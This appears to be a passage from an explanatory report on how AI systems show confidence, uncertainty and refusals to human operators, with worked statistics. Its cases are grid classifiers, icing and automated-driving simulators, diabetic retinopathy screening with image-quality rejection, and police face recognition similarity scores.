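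CISA and its partners advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. As with the turbine alarm for serious cracks, false warnings can far outnumber true ones when failures are rare. The agencies say these errors can cause needless shutdowns, add to operators' mental load and lead to further human mistakes. Yet their generator example requires only that erroneous alarms be "rare", with enough context to act on, while the same list sets a precise limit of 80% on the use of network bandwidth.

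The guidance does not call for a confidence value or quality mark on each output. The agencies recommend dashboards that track the AI's performance, ideally on the screens operators already use. They also recommend tools that explain the AI's decisions, though they call it an open question whether such tools are adequate for industrial plants. They suggest statistical checks for outlier outputs, which would catch a purity of 140% but not the ordinary-looking 98.6%. A plant that already uses OPC UA could close much of this gap by requiring every AI output to carry a status derived from its inputs.

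### Confidence scores for grid operators

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has studied this missing kind of display for power grid operators. According to PNNL's 2023 news release *Want Better AI?*, a few hours of work by a human expert greatly improved an AI system's confidence scores. *Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores* (Fallon, Yin and Anderson, 2022) details a pilot study with much weaker results.

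Fallon and colleagues' classifier had to decide whether a disturbance on the grid was a generator trip, the sudden disconnection of a generator after a fault, or some other event. *Build Smart Grids on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains that the two can look alike because the grid's frequency can fall within a short time both when a generator trips and when generators adjust to changing demand. Fallon's team had one-minute recordings of 207 events on the eastern United States grid from the second half of 2018. An engineer had labelled 42 of them as trips and 165 as other events. The team took some of the classifier's input features from *Event Screening Methods for the Eastern Interconnection Situational Awareness* by Follum, Betzsold and colleagues (2020). Follum's team wanted to select events for automatic daily reports, a task that leaves an analyst time to check a label.

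Fallon and colleagues report that the classifier was 85% accurate. It missed 8 trips and mislabelled 28 other events as trips, which makes its accuracy over the whole set 83%. Labelling every event "other" would have been 80% accurate. Of the 62 events the classifier labelled as trips, 34 (55%) were trips, so an operator who relied on the 85% figure would have trusted a trip label far too much.

The classifier also used softmax to produce a score for each label. To see whether a person could do better, the team recruited one power-systems expert who had trained control-room operators. In the first stage he studied 62 events, knowing which ones the classifier had got right. Beside each error he saw two similar events that it had classified correctly. He then sorted all the events into groups. False trip labels seemed to occur with spikes, bumps in the middle of the recording and harmonic distortion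 (an irregular waveform). He found no pattern in the missed trips.

In the second stage, he spent three hours estimating how likely the classifier was to label each of another 62 events correctly. He started from about 90% for trips and 70% for other events, then adjusted for the features he had noticed. For one event with a large spike, he estimated 60% because the classifier had been right on three of the five such events he had studied.

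Fallon and colleagues then tested which scores predicted the classifier's errors. Its own score did (p = 0.002, meaning that a link this strong would rarely arise by chance). The equation they fitted was:

chance of a correct label = 1 / [1 + exp(6.91 − 19.29 × score)]

A score of 0.4 corresponds to a 69% chance of a correct label, and a score of 0.5 to 94%. The curve is rough, with only 14 errors among the 62 events, but it suggests that the score ranked the outputs usefully but was badly calibrated. An operator who read 0.5 as a 50% chance of being correct would have rejected many correct labels.

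The expert's estimates did not predict the errors (p = 0.29), and slightly fewer labels were correct where he was more confident. Averaging his estimate with the classifier's score did better than the score alone (p below 0.001), while the estimates of a novice, the project's leader, added nothing. Fallon and colleagues see some value in the expert's contribution but could not yet explain why estimates that failed on their own helped in combination. A smaller p-value does not show how many more errors an operator would catch. The study had one expert, and all the events came from the data used to train the classifier.

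The news release reports that the accuracy of the confidence score doubled in some analyses. It refers to results presented at a conference in 2023 but gives no figures for checking the claim. A later article, PNNL (2024), calls the 85% a "confidence score", although it is an accuracy figure. A busy operator could easily confuse the two as well, given that a laboratory that studies confidence scores did so in print.

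The expert's written reasons may be more useful than his numbers. "Right on three of five events with a large spike" gives the kind of event and the small number of cases behind the score, both of which a bare 60% leaves out. PNNL planned to show both the score and the explanation beside the classifier's recommendation. No operator used either in the 2022 study, so the study cannot show whether they would improve decisions.

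Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, measured trust and workload when they introduced an AI assistant into a grid simulation to help with contingency analysis (working out what would happen if a line or generator failed). *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* compares operators' performance on similar problems with and without a recommender. To test a confidence display, such an experiment would need a third condition in which recommendations come with confidence scores. It would also need enough wrong recommendations to show whether operators reject them more often when the score is low.

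### How many flags an operator can handle

Operators already have alarms to handle, and every added mark or warning takes more of their attention. ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm-management standard, treats about six alarms an hour per operator as very likely acceptable and about twelve as the most an operator can manage. Ten or more alarms in ten minutes count as an alarm flood.

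AI outputs could quickly use up that allowance. Suppose an operator gets six alarms an hour and the plant adds 50 AI estimates, each updated hourly. If 10% are marked doubtful and each mark sounds an alarm, the total rises to eleven an hour. A stricter threshold that marks 20% as doubtful would raise it to sixteen, well beyond the limit, even if every mark were justified.

The explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994 is the standard example of alarm overload. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or 25 a minute, and that the control system had shown a valve as open when it was shut. The accident is therefore evidence that operators need better information about doubtful readings as well as fewer alarms, though another alarm about the valve would have added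 to the overload.

The display can mark an estimate as doubtful without sounding an alarm. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm requires a timely response from the operator, and most doubtful estimates do not need such a response. If a broken thermometer feeds ten AI models, a separate alarm for each would be enough to cause an alarm flood, and all ten would have the same cause. It would be better to sound one alarm for the thermometer and silently mark the ten estimates, showing the name of the failed sensor beside each mark.

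Operators can overlook a silent mark, as happened with the "DR" on the *Royal Majesty*. The software could therefore repeat the warning when an operator is about to act on a doubtful estimate, for instance when changing the reactor's temperature setting because of the purity figure. Operators who never use the estimate during a shift would get no extra interruption.

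## Pilots and drivers: confidence displays when seconds count

A control-room operator who sees a doubtful purity estimate usually has minutes to check it, but a pilot whose aircraft is losing lift, or a driver whose automated car can no longer detect the lane, has seconds. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tested pilots and drivers with confidence displays that change over time, nearly always in simulators and often with automation much older than today's.

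### Ice on an aircraft

Ice on a wing can make it stall (suddenly lose lift) at a speed that would normally be safe. Ice on the tailplane can stall the tail instead, which makes the nose drop. The remedies are nearly opposite. For a stalled wing, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, while for a stalled tail, the pilot pulls the nose up and usually returns the flaps to their previous setting. Confusing the two makes things worse, so pilots benefit from good advice about which stall they are in, but bad advice is dangerous.

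In an early experiment reported in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the problem, and nine had a command display that told them what to do. Pilots with either display handled the ice better when its information was correct. When the information was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the command display.

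McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether a confidence value would protect pilots from such errors. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network detected the icing and advised on how to handle it. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, describes the set-up further. The "fixed" group knew only that the aid was 70% reliable overall. The "updated" group saw the aid's confidence in its current advice and in the four cases before it.

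Pilots in the updated group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. According to Price, the fixed group made twice as many errors and was more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when workload was high.

The 70% figure was of so little use because it didn't tell pilots which advice to reject. Suppose there are two possible remedies, the aid picks the right one 70% of the time, and the pilot has no other evidence. A pilot who always follows the aid is right 70% of the time, but one who rejects 30% of its advice at random to allow for its errors is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. To do better than always following the aid, the pilot needs a separate confidence value for each case, and that value has to be lower when the advice is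 wrong.

The change in recovery may matter more than the better first choices. A pilot who has already acted on a diagnosis tends to stick to it, and a low confidence value is a reminder that the other diagnosis is still possible. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

McGuirl and Sarter did not test a group without an aid, so they showed that an aid with updated confidence beats the same aid without it, but not that it beats having no aid. They also gave the updated group both the current value and the recent history, so the study can't separate their effects. A history can be useful because a confidence of 60% means something different after 90% than after 30%.

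### An automated car that shows its uncertainty

Helldin and colleagues (2013) ran a similar test with 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator, where the car drove itself through snow. One group saw seven bars on the instrument panel that showed how able the car was to keep driving; the control group did not. On average, drivers with the bars took control faster when they had to. They also spent more time looking at things other than the road, and they trusted the car less.

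Drivers may have taken over faster despite looking away more because they used the bars to decide when to watch the road, which is the purpose of a confidence display. This reliance is also risky, because a driver who looks up only when the bars fall is poorly prepared to take over if the car fails with all seven bars lit.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a simpler display in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, a single symbol that showed drivers when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had more time left before a collision than the control group did. They also trusted the car more, which is the opposite of Helldin's result.

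Both displays seem to have helped, so average trust is a poor way to judge them. Whether a rise or fall in trust is an improvement depends on whether drivers trusted the car too little or too much before. Designers want drivers' trust to be low when the car is likely to fail and high when it isn't, and an average for the whole drive can't show whether that happened.

A later simulator study, *Automation Transparency*, confirmed part of this. Drivers who received uncertainty information adjusted their trust better, knew more about the situation before it became critical and took over more safely. Eye tracking showed that they also changed where they looked depending on the level of uncertainty. This supports showing several levels, because an on-off warning would not have given drivers the information they needed to adapt in this way.

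The same study did not support Helldin's earlier finding that drivers could spend longer on other tasks. Its visual display significantly increased workload and interfered with other tasks. The evidence that these displays improve safety is therefore stronger than the evidence that they let drivers relax and read.

### How much warning a driver needs

A low-confidence signal may come too late. It evidently came early enough in the icing and driving experiments, but snow and ice build up gradually. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, there is much less time for the car's confidence value to fall.

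Cars that drive themselves only under certain conditions issue a takeover request when the driver must take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover experiments, puts the average takeover time at 2.72 seconds. The means of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on factors such as the driver's age and activity, the traffic and the type of signal. At 120 km/h, a car covers 91 m in 2.72 seconds and 660 m in 19.79 seconds.

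Drivers who take over quickly do not necessarily take over well. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest when the request came three seconds before the hazard, but most safely and with the least effort when it came seven seconds before. Another experiment found the best overall reactions with six seconds' warning, and in a third, drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. The faster takeovers that Helldin found are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they look, and the time left before a collision, which Beller used, is a better measure.

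The software behind the display can use up several of these seconds. Suppose a car is seven seconds from a bank of fog and produces one confidence value per second. The value is normally 90% and drops to 30% as the fog starts to affect the camera, with the first low reading one second later. The car sounds an alert when the displayed value falls below 60%. One reading in 100 is also low for no good reason, say because of a reflection. To stop the display from jumping about, the designer can average the most recent readings:

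| Readings averaged | Low readings before the alert | Time left | False alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 s | 36 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 s | Fewer than 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 s | Almost none |

With ten readings, each low reading lowers the average by only six points, so it takes six of them to bring it below 60%. By then the car is 33 m from the fog, and the average driver needs almost three times as long as the time left. Averaging three readings is much better here, because it delays the alert by one second and removes nearly all the false alerts. The real gain would be smaller, because the calculation treats stray readings as independent, when they often come in runs, for instance while the sun is low.

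A silent display also adds a delay until the driver next looks at it. If a driver looks up from reading to check the bars every ten seconds, a drop will go unnoticed for five seconds on average and ten at worst. In the fog example that is often too long even without any averaging, so the bars cannot replace a takeover request.

A continuous confidence display can alert drivers earlier than a takeover request can. Drivers have to act on a takeover request, so a designer has to hold it back until the need is fairly certain, or drivers will get too many false ones. When a confidence bar falls, drivers only need to look at the road, so a false warning does much less harm. If the car's confidence drops from seven bars to four half a minute before the fog, the driver may already be watching when the request sounds. This is the strongest argument for showing a continuous value in addition to an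 alert, but it applies only to hazards the car can detect in advance.

### What the display costs in attention

The other half of the objection is that the display itself may distract pilots. McGuirl and Sarter checked for this by also having their pilots watch a panel for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session. Every pilot in both groups missed it. According to Price, McGuirl and Sarter took this as a good sign because the confidence display had not made monitoring any worse. Price replies that it couldn't have, since the pilots without the display all missed the failure too. She is right, so the study leaves open whether the display distracts pilots. It also shows that pilots busy with ice had no attention to spare, with or without the display.

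In Price's own experiment, no confidence display improved decisions or changed trust compared with a control group that saw none. Participants chose prescription drug plans with the help of an automated adviser and had 45 seconds for each question. The displays showed the adviser's confidence as a number, a graph, a verbal category or a facial expression.

Price distinguishes between tasks in which people lack information and tasks in which they lack the mental capacity to process what they have. Her participants had every detail of the plans on the screen but too little time to compare them, so a confidence value was one more thing to read. A pilot who cannot tell where the ice is lacks information, so a confidence value can help. Choosing an insurance plan is very different from flying, and participants lost only points for a wrong choice. Still, the result supports her advice to test any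 confidence display against having none before paying for it.

Using another sense can reduce the load on the eyes. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* notes that a visual signal loses much of its effect when the driver's eyes are busy with something else. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) compared a basic visual display with one that indicated the limits of the automation through several senses, including hearing, touch and peripheral vision. Participants drove a partly automated car in a simulator over three sessions, and the automation sometimes cut out unexpectedly.

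With the richer display, drivers paid a more appropriate level of attention, were more aware of whether the automation was on, and trusted it more. These effects varied with the driving situation. Because the richer display also told drivers more about the limits of the automation, the comparison cannot show whether sound and touch would beat a visual display with the same content.

Where the display has to be visual, it should be readable at a glance. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) showed people videos of automated driving in two online studies, with 280 and 238 participants, and found that colour conveyed uncertainty best. None of the participants was driving, so the studies are weak evidence of how drivers would react in an emergency. IMO's rule that ships' displays must never rely on colour alone seems sensible here too, since some drivers are colour-blind.

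A different approach is to interrupt only the people who need it. Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, point out that most research has studied continuous displays, and much less has studied how to detect when a person trusts a system too much or too little. They propose detecting this from the person's behaviour. In a car, the software could sound a tone if its confidence drops while the driver is looking at a phone, and stay quiet if the driver is watching the road. The driver would be interrupted less often, but the software would also have to infer whether the driver is paying attention, and it could get that wrong.

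An experiment in real aircraft lends this idea some support. Smith and Schnell, in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, had pilots carry out other tasks during live combat manoeuvres while automation appeared to fly the aircraft. With a system designed to calibrate their attention, pilots performed better overall, trusted the automation more and had a lower workload. This shows that added guidance need not increase workload in flight, but it does not confirm McGuirl and Sarter's result because the system was not a confidence display.

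### When the confidence is high and the output is wrong

Nearly all the benefits so far come from low confidence values, which make people check or take over. High values have a drawback. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then gave its confidence (25%, 50% or 75%) that the image contained an enemy target, and the student decided whether it did. The confidence values were well calibrated.

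Without an aid, students wrongly reported a target in 36% of sharp images that had none. When the aid was 75% confident, they did so in 63%. In poor images, the rate rose from 57% to 81%. Spain and Bliss regard this as a form of automation bias.

That is not quite fair to the students, because when three images in four contain a target, it makes sense to report one more readily and accept some extra false alarms. Of 24 sharp images marked 75%, 18 contained a target and 6 did not. On average, the students correctly rejected about two of the six but missed more than three of the 18 targets. They got about 17 images right, and would have got 18 right by reporting a target every time. In the poor images, they reported a target about equally often whether or not there was one.

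The students were meant to check the aid, but they made its results slightly worse. They had seen each image for a second and could not look again. Pilots and drivers in an emergency are often in the same position, so a confidence value will help them little unless they can check it against something else, such as the feel of the controls or a clear view of the road. If the operator has no such evidence, a well-calibrated aid may do better alone.

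People outside the car must also judge how far to trust it, with even less information. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), 26 participants played pedestrians in virtual reality. The approaching car either displayed its confidence beside a message that it intended to give way, or expressed its uncertainty through its movement. Participants found the explicit display more effective and preferred it. They also viewed the car more positively when it displayed higher confidence.

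These results come from questionnaires, which measure how people felt about the car. A displayed "90%" probably should not reassure anyone. If stepping in front of a car that fails to stop is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, then by the cost rule in the first section, a pedestrian should cross only when the chance of the car stopping is above 99.9%. A designer could spare pedestrians this calculation by building the minimum threshold into the car and showing the message only once the car's confidence has passed it.

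## Eye screening: refusing to grade a poor image

Automated eye screening already has a minimum threshold of this kind, but it applies to the photograph's quality rather than the confidence value. If the quality is too low, the operator gets no disease result. Unlike a pilot in icing, a nurse usually has time to try again, so a refusal can lead to a better photograph.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, and treatment works best early. Clinics therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes who have no symptoms, and someone has to grade the photographs. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the image or the result. The manufacturer,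 which now calls it LumineticsCore, says more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026).

### From photograph to result

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the sequence:

1. The operator takes four photographs, two of each eye. One is centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.
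2. A quality algorithm checks whether the photographs show the right area and whether the focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. If they fail, it reports whether the problem is the area or the image quality.
3. The operator can make three attempts. If all three fail, the operator gives the patient eye drops that widen the pupils and can then make three more.
4. A set that passes goes to the diagnostic algorithm, which returns "more than mild retinopathy detected" or "not detected".
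5. If no set passes, the final output is "insufficient quality".

The diagnostic algorithm detects features such as microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are the earliest visible sign of the disease. Blur can hide them and make a damaged retina look healthy, so without the quality check the system could clear patients who need treatment.

Poor image quality and low diagnostic confidence need different responses. If a sharp photograph shows a retina on the border between mild and moderate disease, a classifier might give "moderate" a confidence of 55%. A second photograph would probably not raise that value, because the retina itself is borderline, so the patient needs a specialist's opinion. A blurred photograph may get a high confidence value, as in the turbine example, but the nurse should retake it. With a single score for quality and confidence, the nurse would not know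 whether to retake the photograph or refer the patient. IDx-DR keeps the quality check separate and shows no confidence value, so a borderline case and an obvious one can produce the same result.

### The IDx-DR trial

In 2017 Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices in the United States. Practice staff who had never photographed eyes before operated the system after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider photographs of the same eyes through dilated pupils, and a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the system's results. IDx, the manufacturer, funded the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end.

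Among participants who got a result, IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity (detection rate) of 87.4%. Its specificity, the share of people without that level of disease whom it cleared, was 89.5% (556 of 621). The published headline figures of 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity come from a statistical model, which also corrects the specificity for the extra high-risk patients recruited partway through.

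The system gave a result for 819 of the 852 participants whom the reading centre had graded, a coverage of 96.1%. The other 33 count towards neither accuracy figure. According to the reading centre, ten of them had more than mild retinopathy, so their effect on the figures depends on what a clinic does with them:

| The 33 participants without a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
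| Sent home, so the ten are missed | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |
| All referred to a specialist | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

Sending home patients whose images are too poor to grade lowers the sensitivity below the trial's 85% target. Referring them raises it slightly, but also sends 23 people without the disease to a specialist.

The same calculation works for any system. Let s be its sensitivity on gradable patients and r the share of patients with the disease whom it rejects:

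sensitivity if rejected patients go home = s × (1 − r)

sensitivity if rejected patients are referred = s × (1 − r) + r

In the trial, r was 10/208, or 4.8%, so the choice made little difference. If r were 30%, a system with the same 87.4% sensitivity on gradable patients would find 61% of cases under the first policy and 91% under the second. The higher figure can also mislead, because a system that rejected every photograph and referred every patient would have a sensitivity of 100% but save no work. A buyer therefore also needs the number of referrals.

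Published studies often exclude ungradable images from their reported results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a review in which about 30 studies had done this.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used Google's retinopathy system. Before the system arrived, nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks and got the results one to two weeks later. Most nurses felt they could tell whether retinopathy was present but not how severe it was.

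Google's system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). The system's developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain quality. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, mentions blurs and dark areas that might hide the features needed for a definite result.

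Nurses sometimes lost time retaking a rejected image or trying to edit it. Editing is risky because brightening a dark photograph might get it past the quality check without restoring the missing detail. Slow internet connections added to the delays because the system had to upload every image. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

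A rejection also meant that the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses found this especially frustrating when they thought the retina looked healthy. They may often have been right, as 23 of the 33 rejected participants in the IDx-DR trial had mild disease or none. However, the other ten had more than mild disease, and a nurse cannot reliably identify such patients from a blurred photograph.

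In response, Google's researchers changed the study protocol so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image together with the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. Beede reports that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures. Both protocols deferred the case to a person, but under the new one the patient had to travel only if the specialist saw a reason for an examination.

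The field study shows how a threshold affected daily work but did not measure whether patients kept more of their sight. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* later tested the system on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, and specialists checked every image as a safeguard. In the study, 31.5% of patients were referred, but this figure combines referrals for ungradable images with those for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina and poor eyesight.

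### Rejection rates in recent studies

Rejection rates still vary greatly between clinics. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of systems in clinical use, found rates from 3% to 24% in three studies and 36% in another. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Google's system could not grade 20.9% of images for retinopathy. The images came from 4,537 patients at 45 sites.

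The lowest recent share of patients to get a result comes from a German diabetes hospital. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) studied 875 patients admitted there in 2020 and 2021. Staff could not obtain a full set of photographs from 10.5% of them, and IDx-DR rejected the photographs of another 26.1%. The remaining 63.4% got a result. The system's grade exactly matched an eye specialist's examination in 54.2% of the patients with a result, but in only 34.2% of all the patients a specialist examined, including those without a result.

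The original trial reached 96.1% with retakes after a rejection and eye drops. Hunfeld and colleagues used neither, to imitate a busy practice. In the original trial, only 64.7% of participants completed the photographs at the first attempt, almost the same share as in Germany. Two more attempts without drops added about 12 percentage points, and the first attempt with drops added about 20. The patients in the two studies differed, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that the 96.1% depended heavily on retakes and drops, and that a clinic should not expect the same coverage without them.

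### Who goes without a result

An average rejection rate can conceal much higher rates in some groups. In the German study, patients without a result were older and had smaller pupils, which let less light into the camera:

| | Result | Photographs rejected | No full set of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 46.4 years | 61.0 years | 63.9 years |
| Mean pupil width | 4.28 mm | 3.49 mm | 2.65 mm |

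Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm got a result. IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 61% of the 18 patients whose cataract, a clouding of the lens, obscured the view into the right eye.

People with advanced disease were also less likely to have a full set of photographs. Staff could not get one from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. A pattern like this makes r in the formulas above higher than the overall rejection rate, so sending rejected patients home would miss more cases than you would expect from that rate. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019) explains that clinics typically refer patients with ungradable images because half of these patients have significant eye disease.

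Failure rates in the German study also varied with the camera and the nurse. With one of the two camera models, staff failed to get a full set of photographs from 40% of 47 patients. One nurse failed with 15.8% of her patients and another with 3.3%. Hunfeld and colleagues examined each factor separately, so the camera may have looked worse because of who used it or which patients it photographed. Software requirements can also exclude patients. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) points out that IDx-DR requires two photographs of each eye, which is a problem for patients with only one eye. RetCAD, a competing system, can analyse a single eye.

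The evidence on race is less clear. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant racial difference between the participants they could analyse and those they could not. Yet Black participants made up 28% of the 819 in the analysis and 47% of the 73 left out. A standard comparison of these percentages gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But 40 of the 73 were left out because they had no completed reference grade, regardless of whether the system accepted their photographs, so the figures do not show that IDx-DR rejected Black participants more often. Manufacturers should publish rejection rates by group so that readers can check for such a difference.

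### Lowering the threshold

One response to a high rejection rate is to accept poorer photographs. The Indian study of Google's system gives some support for this. Human graders found 596 images ungradable for retinopathy and the system found 947, so the system rejected at least 351 images that the humans could grade. In the study with the 36% rejection rate, an ophthalmologist rejected only 16%.

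A system can also accept images it should reject. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports that an AI system at an Indian health centre accepted 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders considered 50 of the eyes ungradable, and 21 of those had cataracts. The system classed only four of the 50 (8%) as ungradable. It gave the other 46 a disease result from photographs that the human graders could not read, so nobody could use those photographs to check the results.

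A developer can find out which problem a system has by asking specialists to grade a sample of the photographs it rejected. In the German study, specialists could grade only about one in six of the sets that IDx-DR rejected, so lowering the threshold would mostly have produced results from photographs that specialists could not read either. In India the share was at least 37% (351 of 947), so lowering the threshold could have helped more, ideally after training the model on imperfect photographs.

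The sample should go to several specialists, because they also disagree about quality. In the 2019 study of eye care providers, individual readers called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) used two quality checkers and classed an image as ungradable whenever they disagreed, which is cautious but raises the rejection rate.

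The quality threshold can also differ for positive and negative results. If half of a photograph is dark and the other half shows clear bleeding, the visible half justifies a referral. If the visible half looks healthy, the patient still can't be cleared, because the dark half may contain damage. A system could therefore report disease from a partly readable photograph but require a complete one before reporting none. This would speed up some referrals without clearing anyone on poor evidence, though developers would have to test how often shadows and smears caused false alarms.

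### Keeping the threshold and improving the photographs

The other response is to keep the standard and help more patients' images meet it. Eye drops are the best-supported way to do this. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* (2019), two physicians photographed the eyes of 700 people with a handheld camera and graded the images. Without drops, 31.0% of the patients had at least one eye that one or both physicians could not grade, compared with 11.4% with drops.

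Dilating drops took up to 30 minutes in the IDx-DR trial, and in rare cases they can trigger acute glaucoma, a sudden and dangerous rise in eye pressure. Hunfeld and colleagues avoided drops because of this risk, although they cite a study in which only 2 of 6,760 people developed acute glaucoma. The IDx-DR trial gave drops only after several failed imaging attempts, so about three-quarters of participants did not need them.

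Practice also reduces rejections. In the German study, IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 46.9% of the patients a medical student photographed on the first day, and none on the fourth. After a 196-day break, the rate was 18.8%. The student photographed only 86 patients, so the daily figures are rough, but they suggest that clinics should plan refresher training for staff who rarely use the camera.

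Some photographs will still fail, and a specialist can review those, as in the revised Thai protocol. Thailand has 200 retinal specialists and about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and aims to screen 60% of them, or 2.7 million, each year. If a fifth of those screened had ungradable photographs, each specialist would have to review 2,700 cases a year, or about 11 per working day. That is a considerable workload, but without AI it would be 13,500 a year, or 54 per working day. Even with a high rejection rate, the system would remove most of the grading work, provided that specialists did not also have to check every image it accepted.

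## Police face recognition: a similarity score taken for an identification

A detective can't retake a blurred picture from a shop's security camera. Face recognition software compares the picture with a database of known faces and lists the people who look most like the suspect, each with a similarity score. The score measures resemblance but is easily mistaken for a confidence value. Police in the United States have arrested innocent people after treating a name on such a list as an identification.

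### From a photograph to a list of names

Police call the picture of the unknown person the probe image. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a guide by Amazon's cloud-computing business to its own software, sets out the usual steps:

1. The software finds the face in the probe image, cuts it out and turns it upright.
2. A model converts the face into a vector, a list of numbers that should come out similar for every photograph of the same person, whatever the lighting or expression.
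3. The software compares this vector with the stored vector of every face in the database and gives each pair a similarity score, here from 0 to 100.
4. It returns the faces with the highest scores, or only those above a threshold.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition software. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), by a NIST scientist, gives an example of a search that returns eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. The operator sees all eight without a threshold, but only the first with a threshold of 3.0.

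If the person in the probe image is not in the database, a system with a high threshold will usually return nothing, but one without a threshold will still return eight people, because some stored faces always score highest.

### Why 95% similarity is not a 95% chance

Each developer chooses its own scale for similarity scores. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) mentions scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 100 and 300 to 10,000, and warns that the scores "cannot be understood as probabilities". Grother used several algorithms to compare two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm scored the pair 0.4118, a strong match, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm gave a higher score, 0.562, but this was a failed match, because one in 500 pairs of different people would reach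 it.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. Multiplying it by the number of stored faces gives the expected number of false matches in a search. At a rate of one in a million, a search of ten million faces yields about ten false matches.

Even a scale that runs from 0 to 100 does not give a probability. The testing laboratory iBeta tried AWS's software on sharp, well-lit photographs with a threshold of 95. In the group with the worst result, 99.99988% of pairs of different people stayed below the threshold, which leaves about 1.2 false matches per million comparisons. If the suspect is in the database and also scores above 95, the result depends on how many other faces are in it:

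| Faces in the database | Expected false matches | Share of candidates above 95 who are the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 1 million | 1.2 | 45% |
| 10 million | 12 | 8% |

If the suspect is not in the database, the share is zero in every row. This is the base-rate problem from the first section, and the score cannot reflect it because the software calculates the score from two faces alone. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* makes the misreading easier by describing the score as how likely two faces are to be the same person, though it adds that even 99% does not guarantee a match.

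The multiplication assumes that the software compares the probe with each stored face separately. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, some search algorithms work differently, so testers have to measure these algorithms' false matches in actual searches. The multiplication also assumes that the test's rate holds for this probe and database. A poor probe may raise the rate, and a mixed database may lower it because NIST measures the rate on pairs of the same sex, age group and region of birth, while many faces in a police database differ from the suspect in at least one of these.

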